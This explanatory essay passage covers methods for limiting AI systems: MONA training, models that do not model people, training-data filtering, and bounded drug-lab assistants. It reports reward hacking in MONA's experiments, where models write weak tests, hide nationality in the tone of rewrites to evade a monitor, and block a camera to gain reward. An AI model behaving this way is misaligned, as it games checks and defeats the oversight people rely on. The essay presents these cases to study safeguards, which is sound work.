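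Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and poor programs. MONA produced lower scores during training, but its programs did better on the researchers' own thorough tests.

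In one experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewrite alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrites. When a Welsh teacher earned slightly more than she spent, it praised her low debt. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that her expenses left "very little disposable income". A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

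The last setting was a grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one block went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one block in and finished.

The source of the approval was crucial. Another version of the loan experiment replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model. The copy finished the task and its result served as the approval, and the hidden signals came back. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting recommenders by their later results undid the protection provided by a short-term goal.

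MONA also has a drawback that matters especially for superhuman systems. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA might never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. MONA isn't needed in Go, since the rules determine who won. In medicine or finance, an action that nobody understands might be brilliant, or it might exploit a fault in the scoring.

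MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected answers. It removes only the incentive from the training stage where it is used, so a general model could still have unwanted habits from an earlier stage. Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems in early 2025 didn't need the method, because monitoring could catch most tricks and the possible damage was limited. That advice seems outdated after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

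### Leaving out knowledge of people

The limits discussed so far apply to what a system does or is rewarded for, but developers could also restrict what it knows. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. If the system knows nothing about human judgement and its plan looks good to the engineers, the plan probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because it is tailored to the engineers' preferences. They compare this to a student who practises on past exam papers instead of learning the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

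They also worry about software bugs. A bug in a system that solves abstract puzzles might make it solve the wrong puzzles. If a system has a detailed model of what people want, a bug as small as a reversed sign could make it pursue the opposite. Knowledge of human psychology also makes it much easier for a system to manipulate people.

This argument supports limiting a system's effects and also counts against having it pursue human values. A system has to know a great deal about people to pursue their values, and the same knowledge would help it deceive them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that if developers model people at all, they should do it very well.

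Many tasks require modeling people, though. AlphaFold doesn't, but a recommender system is almost entirely a model of people. Even transport planning depends on where people want to go and how long they will wait, and the paper acknowledges that puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. Human feedback is also one of the best ways to tell a system what its task is.

### Filtering the training data

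*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can keep a general model ignorant of a subject, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter checked documents against a list of suspicious terms and let through any that contained fewer than two, which was more than 90% of the total. The strictest version discarded all the others, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage. A milder version used a small language model to review the suspicious documents in the final stage and discarded only 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

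The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous subject matter, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. More importantly, the effect of filtering withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can typically undo this with a few hundred steps.

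These results support Drexler's claim about information that never enters a system, at least for training. But information can also enter during use. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. Filtering therefore does much less to keep information from a model that has a search engine.

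These models were small even for 2025, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to do harm. Removing a subject with this method is also easier than removing a general skill. A developer can discard papers on virology, but knowledge of how to persuade people is scattered across novels, letters and advertisements.

### Combining the limits in a drug laboratory

*Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz, tries to fit such restrictions to particular jobs. It describes systems with enough ability to be very useful in one domain but too little ability elsewhere to escape that domain. For each system, developers would state how large its effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain.

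One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It reads the scientific literature, searches for promising molecules, and tests them on cells or on organoids, which are miniature organs grown in a laboratory. His safeguards correspond fairly well to the methods above:

| Type of limit | In the drug laboratory |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | no good understanding of human psychology, and no skill at copying itself to other computers |
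| Search | a preference for molecules similar to drugs that people have already tested |
| Planning | an outside check of every experiment before it starts |
| Effects | tests on cells and organoids first, with long trials before any patient takes a drug |

These limits don't require the assistant to care about patients, and one limit can catch a failure that another misses. If the search finds a molecule that only appears to work, the trials may expose it. If the assistant proposes a dangerous experiment, a reviewer can reject it, and an assistant that understands little about people will find it harder to persuade the reviewer to approve it.

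But some of the limits conflict with the job. The assistant has to browse the internet, where it could read about psychology and computer security, and medical literature also includes a good deal of psychology. It needs to know which molecules are toxic, and that knowledge would also help a poisoner. Preferring familiar molecules makes the search safer but less likely to find a new kind of drug. Mateusz recognises that the useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in medical research, and he leaves open whether the safe middle range exists.

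He was somewhat encouraged by the uneven skills of language models in early 2025, one of which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. Newer models have closed many such gaps, so developers who want a model that lacks certain abilities now have to create the gaps deliberately. AlphaFold, his example of an existing bounded system, is a much stronger precedent for purpose-built systems than for general ones.

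### Who chooses the limits

A sceptic can object that each method leaves values out of the objective only by putting them somewhere else:

| Method | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Low-impact objective | the readings, the baseline and the weight μ |
| Attainable utility preservation | the extra goals, the baseline and the weight λ |
| Quantilizer | whose actions to trust, and the fraction q |
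| MONA | who approves each step, and how large a step is |
| Data filtering | which subjects are too dangerous |

The baseline against which a system's effects are measured is the best example. Comparing an action with doing nothing isn't neutral, because it treats whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein's system wouldn't deflect an asteroid without a special arrangement. For a recommender, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. The platform could show posts in chronological order, at random or not at all, and each would affect people's beliefs differently. Choosing one of these as the harmless option is a judgement about politics and public life.

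Choosing an acceptable cost raises a similar problem. A proof can show that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.02, but not whether that is low enough. The answer depends on whether the cost is a broken vase or a dead patient, and on who bears it. In the example of watch time and wellbeing, a limit on watch time would have prevented the worst outcomes, but somebody would have had to know roughly where to set it.

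Naiff and Goel (2023) reply in *Low-impact agency* that low impact should still be a much easier target than the full range of human values. The experiments give this claim some support. Random goals were enough to protect crates, people and green cells, so the designers didn't need to know which of these mattered. A quantilizer's designers have to judge whether professionals usually behave acceptably, which is far easier than describing everything that could go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had to define only one dangerous subject.

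Mistakes can also be less serious. If λ is too high, a robot stands still and its owners notice. Developers who start with strict limits and relax them slowly will often see a problem while it is small, although Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about a sudden jump still applies. By contrast, a flawed objective that is meant to cover all human values may seem to work well until the system becomes powerful.

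The reply is strongest where people already agree on what normal conditions are. A factory manager knows that the machines should still work at the end of the day, and drug regulators have long experience of setting acceptable risks. The reply is much weaker for systems meant to change what people think or how they live, because people who disagree about what is normal in those areas are largely disagreeing about values.

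Researchers could measure this difference by asking several independent teams to set limits for the same drug laboratory, and other teams to write an objective covering everything that should matter in its work. They could then repeat the exercise for a news feed. If Naiff and Goel are right, the teams that set limits should agree with each other much more than the teams that wrote objectives, at least for the laboratory. If the teams disagreed about the limits for the news feed as much as about its objective, limits would not have made that problem easier.
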